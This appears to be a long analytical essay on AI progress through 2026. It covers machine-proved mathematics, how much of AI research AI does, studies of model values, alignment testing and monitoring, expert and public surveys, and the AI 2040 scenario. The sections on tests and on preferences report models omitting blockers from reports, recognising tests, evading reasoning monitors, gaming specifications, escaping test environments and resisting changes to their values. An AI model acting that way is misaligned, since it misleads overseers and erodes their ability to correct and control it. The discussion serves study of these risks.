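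### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians also enjoy difficult thinking for its own sake, but mathematics has no rule against machines. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten new mathematical results. In *Mathematicians need to act*, the PhD student Tasmin Chu noted that they had cost only about $2,000 in computing, and described spending a day "crashing out" over them along with some leading mathematicians. Coda Story reports that others feared for their jobs, or objected that AI companies had used mathematicians' work without credit or payment.

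In September an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a $1 million reward for each. Two days later the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 people at Berkeley that students might be entering a profession that "might not even exist". According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), the audience was angry and kept interrupting him. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he never again expected to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". He could still prove theorems if he liked, but he no longer thought they would go unproved without him.

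Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks this may be the "Move 37" of mathematics, a reference to a move in AlphaGo's match with Lee that commentators at first took for a mistake. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Claude also drafted a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it was 250,000 pages long and Alpöge thought it too poor to publish.

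So people now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do not understand why, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked in an interview quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Mathematicians can still work on explaining it. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants the profession to care less about who proves a theorem first and to give more credit for explaining and checking proofs, and for finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) similarly compares mathematics to astronomy. Mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, and now they have a separate instrument whose output they must interpret.

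Tao's plan is sensible for the next few years, but it depends on people remaining better than AI at explaining mathematics. Astronomers have secure jobs because telescopes cannot interpret what they record, but an AI system that can find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may soon be able to explain it well in a lecture.

De Toffoli and Duede make a more radical proposal in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They would define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight, so Claude's 17 million lines would not count as one. They are right that mathematicians have always wanted more from a proof than certainty. But a new definition would not reopen the question that many mathematicians had hoped to answer, which is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

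Others say their reasons for doing mathematics are unaffected. The International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia in July, before the largest of these results. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that even attendees who expected machines to overtake them at everything thought this would not change why anyone might want to do mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a major prize, advised worried students to keep learning, because nobody knows how the world will turn out. *Math after AI* (2026), whose writer shares both the excitement and the grief, describes the satisfaction of exploring the unknown with only one's mind, and argues that no mathematician would stay in the profession if the process were not satisfying.

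The grief makes sense, because a mathematician overtaken by machines loses something that a chess player does not. A grandmaster who can never beat the best program can still win tomorrow's tournament, and the win will be as real as any in 1950. But a theorem can have only one first proof. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, someone who had spent twenty years on it could still look for a shorter or more beautiful proof, but she could no longer be the first to prove it. Mathematicians could organise contests that exclude AI, as school olympiads do, but these would have to use problems that a machine could already solve.

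All of this evidence comes from essays, talks and interviews produced within a few months of the shock, and people with the strongest feelings are the most likely to write essays. Some effects may also take longer to appear, since Lee took more than three years to retire. Figures on how many students choose mathematics and how many departments still hire would be better evidence, but they will not reflect the events of autumn 2026 until 2027 at the earliest.

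### Kempes and Krakauer on science after discovery

Kempes and Krakauer think scientists would still have plenty to do even if a superintelligence solved every practical problem. In Nautilus, they imagine aliens landing on Earth already knowing everything scientists hope to find out. People would have to learn to communicate with them. Then they would have to learn what the aliens knew, which might take generations, and argue about what it meant wherever it did not fit human ideas. The amount of interesting work might even increase.

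The argument works well against the idea that science ends when somebody else has the answers. Physics students spend years learning what others discovered long ago, and many find those years the most exciting of their lives. Nobody can understand something on another person's behalf, at least until machines can install knowledge directly, as in Bostrom's deep redundancy.

But the scientists in this story have become students. Some would be happy with that. Others went into science to discover something nobody knew, and the aliens would have taken that chance away, just as Claude took away the Riemann hypothesis. The aliens might also be excellent teachers, and then the work of interpretation would not last for generations.

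Paying human scientists is a further problem. Kempes and Krakauer accept that usefulness is a good reason to invest in science, although they don't think it explains well what science means. If machines supply the useful results, that reason no longer applies to human scientists. Chess players have always been in this position because nobody needs chess, and only a few make a living from prizes, teaching and audiences. A government that can get its vaccines from a machine might still pay people to understand how the vaccines work, as it pays for orchestras, but it would probably pay far fewer people.

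## What present AI systems show

The systems that outdid mathematicians in 2026 are also evidence about a singularity. AI companies have started to measure how much of their research these systems do, which bears on whether an intelligence explosion has begun. Researchers have also tested whether the systems pursue the ends people give them.

### What would count as an intelligence explosion

AI could help a great deal with AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Drawing on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign of rapid acceleration to come, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

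Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced systems within months, even without more computing power. The two main obstacles are that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training a new system can take months. Forethought thinks better algorithms might overcome both, since past improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient.

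On this account, the evidence would be progress that keeps getting faster because of the AI systems' own research, not because a company has bought more chips or hired more people. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI ability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. But that change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and people were still doing nearly all the research then. Epoch AI adds in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

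### Anthropic's 26 per cent

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that could help the public follow what happens inside AI companies. The other two concern the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power.

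IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. To calculate this figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the results from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

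The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months may not reflect a jump in ability, because a measure with a pass mark can jump while ability improves steadily. If a class improves steadily and most of its pupils start just below the pass mark, the share who pass will rise sharply in a single term. Many tasks may have moved from "collaboration" to "leads" in this way. Another weakness is that one Claude model graded the work of another, and the two may share blind spots. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can check figures like this one.

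The share of research that AI leads is also different from the speed of research. In its August 2026 risk report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Yet Claude does nearly all of the company's coding, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The weak-link argument from economics explains how research can speed up much less than coding. Suppose that coding takes up half of a project and waiting for experiments takes up the other half. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55 per cent as long as before, so research goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

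In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value. A reader objected that good companies review code before accepting it, so its quality would have to fall a long way for this to be true. The objection has some merit, but code can pass review and still have little value.

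Claude also seems to be improving at deciding what to do next, which is harder to automate than coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice was at least as good 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If that continues, people will soon do much less to direct research. But the experiment tested only single steps in sessions that people had begun, and choosing a good project takes a different skill from choosing its next step.

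### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, though AI is automating some parts of the research with people still involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, an article on the news site Decrypt (October 2026), reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

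An index like this has to combine tests of very different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, shows one way of doing it. The method gives every model an ability, A, and every test a difficulty, D, and then finds the values that best fit all the known scores with the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

Here s measures how sharply scores on a particular test rise with ability. If s is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, one a point above that scores 73 per cent, and one two points above scores 88 per cent. Because the sets of tests given to different models overlap, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never given the same test.

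But the formula does not guarantee that a one-point gain means the same thing everywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares such an index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Capability could therefore be accelerating even if the index rises in a straight line, and a bend in the line could be an artefact of the tests. This weakens Google DeepMind's evidence somewhat, though an explosion of the kind Forethought describes should be large enough to show up on any reasonable scale.

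Six weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own and said people would keep overseeing it.

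His impression may be compatible with the October report's measurement. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in progress that was not accelerating. The companies also have different incentives in the two settings. A safety report that found a dramatic acceleration would raise difficult questions about whether to release the model, whereas an interview is a chance to impress customers and investors.

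Independent scores do not suggest an intelligence explosion. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but frequent releases do not necessarily make each model much better than the last. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Neon, the newest of the four, scores 61 on the firm's intelligence index, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon. Neon's larger advantage is that it costs about 17 per cent less per task and takes about 40 per cent less time.

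It seems that by late 2026 AI was doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, but no company had shown that this was making each advance speed up the next. Companies may also have stronger models they have not released, so outsiders would probably learn of a real take-off some time after it began.

### Preferences under forced choice

Even if superintelligent systems were developed slowly, their goals would remain an open question. Under the orthogonality thesis, such systems could have almost any goal, so researchers have tried to find out which goals training produces.

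In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred what language models value from their choices, somewhat as economists do with consumers. They described two outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or some people being saved from an illness, and required the model to pick the one it preferred. They did this for many pairs drawn from a list of 500 outcomes, asking about each pair several times and in both orders. They then looked for *utilities*, numbers for how much the model values each outcome, that would predict its choices. Under their statistical model, if the gap between two utilities equals one standard deviation of the random variation in the comparison, the language model should choose the outcome with the higher utility about 84 per cent of the time.

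A system that answered at random would produce no sensible utilities, because it might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and fell below 1 per cent in the largest. When questions were open-ended and did not list two options, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

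"Utility Engineering", a 2025 paper, found that AI models had some unattractive preferences that no developer had asked for. It calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were also less willing to accept changes to their values, as instrumental convergence predicts.

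The ten-to-one ratio can make a small bias in a model's answers look like a large difference in how it values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated the ratio by fitting a curve in which each additional life saved adds less utility than the one before. If a model's answers barely distinguish between saving one person and saving ten, a very slight preference for one nationality is enough to produce a ratio of ten to one.

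Critics also objected to forcing models to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in how a question was asked could substantially change the values a model appeared to have. They re-examined the comparison of lives and argued that forcing a model to choose hides its indifference when it would have given a neutral answer. Averaging over both orders of the options does not solve this problem, because a model that always picks the first option comes out as indifferent when it may only have a habit of picking whichever comes first.

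This criticism weakens the particular rankings more than the general finding. Answers with no underlying structure would be less consistent than these were, and more capable models gave more consistent answers. But the structure might come from patterns in human writing about countries and money, which the model reproduces when asked an odd question. The preferences would matter much more if they also guided a system that was spending money or allocating medicine, and a questionnaire cannot establish that.

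### Values in ordinary conversations

Anthropic studied the values its model Claude expresses when people use it for their own purposes. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and removed the purely factual ones, which left about 308,000. A Claude model then identified the values Claude had expressed in each conversation, meaning the considerations that seemed to guide its answer.

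The study identified 3,307 different values. Helpfulness and professionalism were the most common, and each appeared in about 23 per cent of the conversations. Many others depended on the subject. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events. It strongly supported the user's values in 28 per cent of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent, mostly when someone wanted help with something harmful. In a few conversations, Claude expressed values such as dominance and amorality, probably because users had bypassed its training.

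These results are quite reassuring about everyday use. Claude mostly expressed the values that Anthropic had tried to give it, in conversations that nobody had designed as a test. But a system that judges conversations may be inclined to find the values it was itself trained to express, and a polite answer about a cover letter is weak evidence of what the same model would do if it controlled a company. The high rate of support is also ambiguous, because good advisers and flatterers both support most of what people want.

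### Tests and monitoring in late 2026

AI systems now do long tasks with little supervision, so developers test their conduct as well as their answers. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool made these omissions much less common.

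An employer who received a finished-looking report might never discover that the file was missing. The failure is small, but people who cannot tell what a system has left undone have lost a little control over it. Google DeepMind examines related faults in its report on Argon, including cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", which means satisfying the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose.

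According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise, so its good results are weaker evidence than the same results from a model that doesn't recognise the test.

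Records of real work partly avoid this problem. Anthropic runs a system that checks its agents' actions before they happen and can block them. IT之家 reports that the system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions the company analysed from August 2026, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system reviews completed work and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of those go to a person.

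The rate is low, and some of the blocked actions were probably harmless. But the figures count only what the monitors noticed, and people see only one in 2,000 of the transcripts the monitors flag. If companies run a hundred times as many agents at the same error rate, there will be two million blocked actions a month. Some failures have been more serious. Agents at more than one company have escaped their test environments.

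### Whether conduct would survive a jump in ability

The good conduct of present AI systems may not last, because a machine might cooperate only while cooperation served its goal, as Bostrom warned. More thorough testing of these systems cannot settle this, since none of them is powerful enough to do without people.

Today's faults will not necessarily grow. Some come from incompetence, so a model that loses track of a missing file may become more reliable as it improves. Engineers can also correct the faults they find, but greater ability makes some faults, such as evading monitors, harder to find.

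Anthropic, quoted in The Decoder, worries that if AI systems trained their own successors, rare cases of misalignment might compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Suppose each generation of models drifts one unit further from what people intended. Without correction, the drift reaches 50 units after 50 generations. If people check each new generation and remove half of the accumulated drift, it never exceeds two units.

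The outcome depends far more on the checking for faults than on the size of the original fault. People now do much of this checking, or at least decide how AI systems should do it. If AI led nearly all AI research, people could keep this role only by insisting on it, and a company that waited for them would fall behind one that didn't.

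## Surveys of experts and the public

Whether people keep checking AI systems will depend partly on what they expect from AI and what they want from it. Surveys cover both, and readers can easily confuse them. For example, someone who expects AI to take most jobs may hate the idea, and someone who wants AI to develop more slowly may expect it to speed up anyway.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

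The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, a long time ago in this field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers of its 2,778 respondents, who had all published at six leading conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked them to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

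The median researcher put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 10 per cent and of an extremely bad one at 5 per cent. Most (68 per cent) thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but answers varied widely, and 38 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance.

Most of the researchers surveyed, 64 per cent, gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Nearly half of those who leaned towards a good outcome still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one, and 59 per cent of the pessimists saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely good one.

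The researchers were also divided about an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median answer was that it had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median researcher saw only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after matching them, and a 60 per cent chance after 30 years. Many therefore seem to have expected slower improvement than Good did.

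### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues randomly split respondents into groups and worded similar questions differently for each. One group estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another when they could do every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two should come at nearly the same time, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Perhaps people who have just thought about surgeons and truck drivers find it harder to imagine machines doing those jobs.

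The risk figures are also somewhat inconsistent. The average probability was 9 per cent for extremely bad outcomes on the five-part scale, but 16 per cent for a direct question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because human extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome. Dividing 100 points among five outcomes probably lowered the first figure by reminding people of the other possibilities.

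Another version of the direct question asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. Although this category is narrower, the median answer rose from 5 to 10 per cent. But the share of respondents who answered 10 per cent or more rose only from 47 to 51 per cent. Because people favour round numbers, this small shift was enough to move the median from one common answer to the next.

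A different study in 2023 found a much larger effect. Respondents put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but at roughly one in 15 million (about 750,000 times lower) when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the researcher survey by the group that runs it, replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who meant a tiny chance would more naturally enter 0 or 1 per cent than 5. That is a reasonable reply for AI researchers, who work with probabilities, but it is less reassuring about surveys of the public.

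### Who answers

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, offered to pay them, and got replies from 15 per cent. People who worry about AI might have been more likely to reply, but the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5 per cent, which is a better reason to trust the result.

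Self-selection can greatly affect survey results when organisers have less control over who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Their median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. The question differed slightly and was asked two years later, but people who attend an event about a danger are likely to be worried about it already. Similarly, Epoch AI found that three-quarters of the volunteers in one of its forecasting surveys gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of more than 10 per cent.

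A survey's questions can also steer people towards whatever its designers care about. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried to avoid this by asking an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses, from about 4 per cent of those invited. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use, the most common answer, and 7 per cent for jobs.

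O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, but a person's greatest worry is not always the worst thing she thinks could happen. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent may reasonably worry more about the misinformation she sees every day. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, and about as many named the concentration of power. These are also fears about who or what will run the world.

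### The expert panel of 2026

More recent forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute chooses its experts, so there is no response rate comparable to those of the researcher surveys. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026.

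The panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would matter as much as electricity, 24 per cent as much as agriculture, and 11 per cent as much as the rise of humans, Vinge's own analogy for a singularity. Superforecasters gave similar answers, having raised their estimates considerably since the summer of 2025. The scale measures only the size of the change, so plenty for everyone and the end of humanity could both score ten.

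Fifty-eight per cent of experts and 70 per cent of superforecasters expected the effect on the United States over 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42 per cent of the public. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100, most likely around 2050. Respondents were forecasting whether most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so they had to predict other panellists' opinions as well as the technology.

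In some of its other questions, the institute asks separately how fast AI will improve and what effects that would have. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), its study with economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, takes this approach to growth, employment and inequality. This is useful because two economists may both forecast ordinary growth for different reasons. One doubts that AI will get much better, and the other thinks weak links would hold growth back even if it did. A dramatic advance in AI should change the first economist's forecast but not necessarily the second's.

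The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses the same method to examine how the speed of AI progress affects safety. Experts' forecasts imply that the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity is five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because rapid progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt.

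### What the public expects

Many members of the public are more frightened than the experts. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought people would probably lose control of it. These figures are shares of respondents, while the researchers' 5 per cent is a probability, so they cannot be compared. Someone who answers "somewhat likely" may mean a chance of 20 per cent or 60.

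In the same survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone who worries that AI endangers humanity can consistently keep using a chatbot, since one person stopping does nothing to make humanity safer.

Opinion varies between countries. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited and only 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were. In Britain, O'Donovan and colleagues compared their researchers' answers with those from a 2023 survey of the public and found that 36 per cent of the public, but fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers, thought AI could not improve people's lives. Both groups chose disinformation,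 the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the three leading harms. The researchers differed mainly in seeing more benefits.

### What people would choose

Preferences are more consistent than forecasts, at least in the United States. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers. Only about half thought it that important for the government to promote innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

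A 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such restrictions, commissioned the poll and may have influenced its wording, but the answers are consistent with those in polls by news organisations.

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35 per cent of researchers said that progress slower than the current speed would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 39 per cent chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Opinion may have shifted towards slowing down, since so much happened in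 between, but the two surveys asked different people different questions.

It is harder to find out what people would give up to get what they want. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) comes closer than most surveys by asking American national security experts how much risk they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. A majority put the actual risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. Polls of the general public seldom ask about such trade-offs, so respondents can say they want human control, secure jobs and new cures without saying which they would give up. "Control" could also mean control by voters, a president or a company.

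### A short and poor track record

Nobody can yet check long-run forecasts, but some shorter-run ones can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, so the scores give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction.

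AI researchers have also been surprised by progress in their own field. The 2023 respondents were asked about 39 tasks, and solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics was one of the few they did not expect AI to manage within ten years. An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026, less than three years after the survey, and Alpöge and Claude solved another in November by proving the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers' forecast for machines that can do every task had already moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six. These errors suggest that the dates are too late, but they are little evidence about whether the outcome will be good, because people who underestimate a technology's power may still judge its dangers correctly, or may overestimate or underestimate them.

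### Survival, wealth and purpose on one scale

A scale from extremely good to extremely bad also does not show which future respondents have in mind. If two researchers expected the future that Vinge described, with comfortable humans and machines in charge, one might call it extremely good because people would flourish, and the other extremely bad because people would have lost power for ever. The direct question has a similar problem, since it combines extinction with severe disempowerment. AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how much of the median 5 per cent refers to people dying, and that some respondents wrote in other disasters.

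Elon University in North Carolina has asked more specifically about agency and purpose. In a canvass published with Pew in 2023, 56 per cent of 540 experts thought that by 2035 machines would not be designed to let people easily control most of the decisions they make with technology. In another, published in 2025, about 300 experts considered how AI would change twelve human traits by 2035. They expected more harm than good to nine, including people's sense of agency and their sense of identity and purpose, but were more hopeful about curiosity, problem-solving and creativity. Half thought the overall change would be about equally good and bad. These experts chose whether to respond, and many were commentators on technology, so the percentages may not represent experts in general.

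The 2026 forecasting panel also gave mixed answers. Most experts thought AI would make Americans better at solving problems, but 68 per cent thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, and the public gave almost the same answers. If they are right, AI could weaken the relationships that Bostrom expects to supply much of the purpose in a solved world.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information caused the most extreme concern. Such concern was lower about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless, and lowest about it leaving people struggling to find meaning in their lives. Researchers may think, as Chapman does, that people would cope well without work, or they may simply have thought the problem was a long way off, since their combined forecast gave the full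 automation of jobs a 50% chance only by 2116.

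## Scenarios for human institutions after superintelligence

Anyone writing a detailed scenario has to say, year by year, who pays people after they lose their jobs and who commands the army, whereas someone answering a survey can call the future "extremely good" without describing it. Writing a scenario is therefore a good way to test whether a hoped-for future is consistent. If a plan needs rival countries to stop at the same moment but gives them no way to check on each other, the writer will notice the problem on reaching that year.

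A scenario is a poor guide to how likely its events are. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway AI, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the story roughly follows the course of events they consider most likely, though their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035. The most likely date can still be unlikely. Someone who gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance, and every other year less, will set her story in 2027 but expect it to be wrong.

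### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, Plan A, about how things might go well. Its launch statement, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it assumes the American government makes only good choices, while every other government follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The scenario examines only whether Plan A would work if America behaved this well. The plan's overall chance of success also depends on how likely America is to do so. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports that the scenario's writers put Plan A's chances at between 3 and 15 per cent.

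The two governments begin by taking joint control of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace the existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that inspectors from both countries can monitor. The writers estimate this would catch 98.5 per cent of them. Both countries then raise the permitted level of AI together, and in the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They keep those systems in sealed data centres and use them to work on alignment and other problems.

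They can't wait for ever, because treaties lapse and chips keep improving. China might also have hidden the missing 1.5 per cent, which Plan A estimates could give it a decisive lead after a little over a decade. Yet Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, say that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. These two parts of the plan do not fit together well, because an indefinite pause would be safe only if inspectors kept finding hidden chips faster than their owners could use them.

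Kokotajlo doubts the real world will get this far. He thinks alignment can probably be solved, but not in the time companies are likely to allow.

### Paying everyone

In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Governments cap the amount of computing, sell permits to use it, and pay the proceeds to the public as a citizens' dividend. The dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

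American output is now about $90,000 a person, so even the first payment would cost more than the whole present federal budget. The 2035 payment would need output per person to be about eighteen times what it is today, and that is if the government gave all of it away. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Plan A has growth of 50 per cent in 2032. If output grew at its usual pace until then, it would have to more than double in each of the next three years. Alexander does mention triple-digit growth, so the sums can be made to work, but they leave very little for building the factories that the growth depends on. (The writers adjust their dollar figures for steep falls in prices, so this comparison is rough.)

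A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of roughly 70 per cent a year. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, which leaves out robots, growth reaches 15 per cent. Windfall Trust notes that critics dispute Plan A's assumptions about the returns to automated research and how fast new technology spreads. If building sites and power lines hold back growth, the dividend would be much smaller, though the idea of paying one would still be viable.

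Real proposals are far more modest. Windfall Trust describes a plan from Anthropic that starts with wage insurance and savings accounts invested in capital. It would expand unemployment insurance if joblessness reached recession levels, and introduce something like a basic income only if joblessness rose to unprecedented levels. Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* mentions two other proposals. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI companies, and Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, proposed an AI dividend to insure workers who lose their jobs.

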